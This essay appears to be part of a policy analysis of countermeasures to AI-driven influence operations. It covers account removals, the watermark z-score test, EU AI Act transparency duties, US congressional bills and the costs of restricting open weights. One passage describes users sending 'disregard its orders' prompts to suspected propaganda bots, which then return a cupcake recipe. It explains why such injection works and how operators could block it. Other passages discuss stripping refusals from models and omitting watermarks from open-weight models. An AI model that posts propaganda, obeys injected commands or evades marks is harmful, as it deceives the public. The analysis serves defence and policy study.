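People who believe that influence operations find it harder to distribute text than to produce it tend to favour this measure, because a self-hosted operator cannot ignore it. Olejnik also favours it, though his argument starts from the spread of downloadable models.

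Most of the evidence on how well account removals work comes from the operators themselves. The Chinese user said platforms quickly removed many of the accounts attacking Sanae Takaichi. Most of those accounts' posts might have failed anyway. Sellek did not explain why so many of IntelEye's accounts were useless. Platforms also have a poor record in places they neglect. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) recall in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* that Facebook had two Burmese speakers reviewing posts when hate speech spread on the platform in Myanmar. AI agents that vary their timing and wording will make coordination harder to spot. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia add that aggressive removals can feed conspiracy theories, and that too much openness about detection methods can help operators evade them.

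### Exposure by journalists and by users

Publishing an operation's methods can work against any operator, because it warns readers and editors as well as platforms. Providers of hosted chatbots have the most to contribute, since they see the private requests. When an operation runs its own model, as CopyCop does, outsiders have to rely on public traces. The best sign that exposure has an effect is still Stop News's move away from AI images after it was exposed.

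Day and colleagues describe ordinary users who suspect that a program is running an account and reply by telling it to drop its task and do something silly. In their example, an account with a Russian flag as its picture was spreading false claims about the war in Ukraine. A user told it to disregard its orders and asked for a cupcake recipe, and it supplied one.

A stranger's reply can sometimes override an operator's instructions because the model receives both as one stream of text and may follow whichever seems more pressing. Day and colleagues call this jailbreaking, though the stranger wants a harmless answer and has no refusal to overcome. Removing a model's refusals therefore doesn't protect an operator against it. Operators can protect themselves by having a person check each reply before posting it, or by using a model trained to ignore instructions from strangers.

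The cupcake exchange is known from an unverified screenshot. Day and colleagues did not measure how often the test succeeds or whether it changes what onlookers believe, and they warn that an account that passes may wrongly seem genuine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suspected accounts are automated, that 30% of those produce the recipe when asked, and that 2% of the human-run accounts do so as a joke. Of the 48 accounts that produce a recipe, 30 are automated, so a recipe is decent evidence of automation. Of the 952 that don't, 70 are automated. That is 7.4%, compared with 10% before the test, so a normal reply is almost no evidence that an account is genuine.

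Day and colleagues see the practice as a peaceful way to weaken a false impression of consensus, and think a mistaken accusation does little harm. That may be too generous, since people could also use the practice to taunt opponents. Day and colleagues accept that it needs support from platforms or governments to work at scale.

Platforms can help by showing users more about an account. When X began to display locations, several popular accounts that posted about US politics under names such as "IvankaNews_" turned out to be based in other countries. Virtual private networks can hide a location, and living abroad does not make someone part of an influence operation. But knowing an account's location is useful whether a person or a model writes the posts.

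### Marks and labels

A label tells readers that AI made something, while a machine-readable mark lets software check. Marks can be metadata, which is information attached to a file, or watermarks in the content. One kind of text watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word and makes the model slightly favour one half. A detector with the key counts how many of a text's n words, g, come from the favoured halves and calculates

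$$z=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

The z-score measures how far the count is from the half that chance would produce. If 65% of the words in an 800-word article are from the favoured halves, z is about 8.5, which practically never happens by accident. With the same share in a 40-word comment, z is only 1.9, and about one unmarked comment in 25 would score at least that high. Watermarks of this kind are least reliable for the short posts that influence operators publish in bulk.

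The software that runs the model adds such a watermark, so anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out. A developer can try to train a mark into the weights instead, but further training might weaken it, just as it weakens refusals. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a law firm's summary, reports that the European Commission has found that no single technique is enough to comply with the EU's AI Act and expects providers to combine several.

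Provenance marks can also identify genuine material. A news agency can attach a cryptographic signature to its photographs, and a forger with an uncensored model cannot produce that signature. The forger can still publish unsigned pictures, so this helps only if readers or platforms learn to expect a signature.

Marks on AI output support the case for hosted safeguards because they help a provider trace what its own model produced. They matter less to sceptics, who think simple fakes made without AI are just as effective. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia suspect that visible labels may make AI content seem normal instead of discrediting it. Widespread labelling could also lead readers to trust unlabelled content. There is no solid evidence of either effect in influence operations.

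### What EU law requires

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems people build with them. According to EU Reporter (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers of such models have documentation and copyright duties. Open models are exempt from the documentation duties but not the copyright duties, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A model that poses a systemic risk loses the exemption, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk.

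| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model | Model developers | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | Exempt under a suitable free licence, unless the risk is systemic |
| Comply with copyright rules | Model developers | As above | Not exempt |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Developers of models with such risks | As above | Not exempt |
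| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Providers of AI systems | 2 August 2026 | Systems covered, bare models not |
| Add machine-readable marks | Providers of AI systems | 2 August 2026; older systems by 2 December 2026 | Systems covered, bare models not |
| Label deepfakes and some public-interest texts | Those who use the systems, except for purely personal purposes | 2 August 2026 | Covered |

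The dates for marks and labels come from Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), which covers the July amendments. These gave older systems four extra months to add marks, and that period ended this week. The amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models, according to Compliance Hub. Fines for breaking either set of rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

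The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how the rules apply to downloaded models. Someone who publishes only weights has no duty to mark anything, but a company that builds a chatbot on those weights does, as does an organisation that develops an interactive system for its own use. AI agents that deal with people have to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, so an agent posing as an American voter would break the rules.

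The labelling requirement also covers users outside the EU if they foresee that their material will circulate there, for instance because they post a deepfake on the open internet. So CopyCop is probably legally required to label its deepfakes. But its operators are in Moscow, already hide their identities, and have little reason to fear a fine from a European regulator.

The labelling duty also has exceptions. People who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity don't have to label them, even if they share them on social media, though somebody working for a troll farm could not rely on this exception. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The AI Act doesn't require platforms to label content they merely carry for others, but the Commission encourages them to preserve existing marks, and they have separate obligations under the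 Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia found in April 2026 that the rules for open models put "no meaningful barrier" in the way of someone who removes a model's refusals. The labelling duties that began in August do not change that, but they may make legitimate companies' output easier to recognise, which would leave platforms with less unmarked material to examine.

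### The bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice.
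- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A July summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), describes published safety plans for large developers that cover catastrophic risks and the security of model weights.

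Power to block a release matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a regulator can still shut down a hosted service after its release. But these bills are about severe dangers, and a regulator would struggle to show that writing good political comments makes a model too dangerous to publish. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, but propaganda that a user asked for does not clearly count as unintended.

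An older Senate bill deals with open release directly. Under S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, releasing an open-source system counts as deploying it, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains. Developers would first have to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, and the penalty for violations would be $1 million a day. The bill covers only systems whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model with N weights on D tokens is

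$$C\approx 6ND$$

Meta trained the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the kind of model CopyCop is thought to use, on about 15 trillion tokens. This works out to about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, enough for the EU to treat it as a general-purpose model but only about 1/140 of the threshold in S. 2938. The bill could therefore delay the next generation of open models without covering the models that propagandists are known to use.

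This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

### The costs for research and political speech

Limits on open weights would restrict people who have done nothing wrong. *TamperBench* could not have tested defences without models that could be freely altered, and independent auditors would need permission from the companies they want to examine. CFG proposes conditional access, which would let researchers work with powerful models that the public cannot download. This could meet much of the need, but it favours well-known institutions and requires somebody to decide who counts as a researcher.

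AI companies have also objected. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter against them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it appeared. Anthropic did not sign but said it opposed a ban. Masnick replied that the restrictions Anthropic did favour would take away everything that makes open models good.

The objection about political speech is that a few companies would decide what people can write with AI. The developer of the removal software told NPR that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate", and that restrictions would leave unrestricted models in the hands of the powerful. He has a point about influence operations, because Russia and China can train or alter their own models, while a small opposition party depends on what others publish. Supporters of restriction can reply that they want to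 prevent weapons and cyberattacks, not political writing, and that a party can already write almost any lawful leaflet with available models. That reply is sound, but it also means that restricting new models would do little about propaganda.

Action against accounts can also harm legitimate users. Party volunteers who all share one message on the same evening are in fact coordinated, and a dissident may need a false name to stay safe. Operators can also try to turn a platform's enforcement against the people they want to silence, as Chinese operators claimed to have done to Hui Bo. Platforms can reduce these errors by checking who controls the accounts instead of what they post, and by requiring proof of identity only where the risk is high, as Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia propose. A dissident asked for that proof would still have to trust the platform with a real name.

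Labelling requirements are the mildest restriction, since people may still publish whatever they like. The EU has separate disclosure rules for satire and art, and it exempts private individuals who act for purely personal reasons. A small campaign group that uses a deepfake to mock a minister may not qualify for the personal exemption, and would then have to follow the satire rules.
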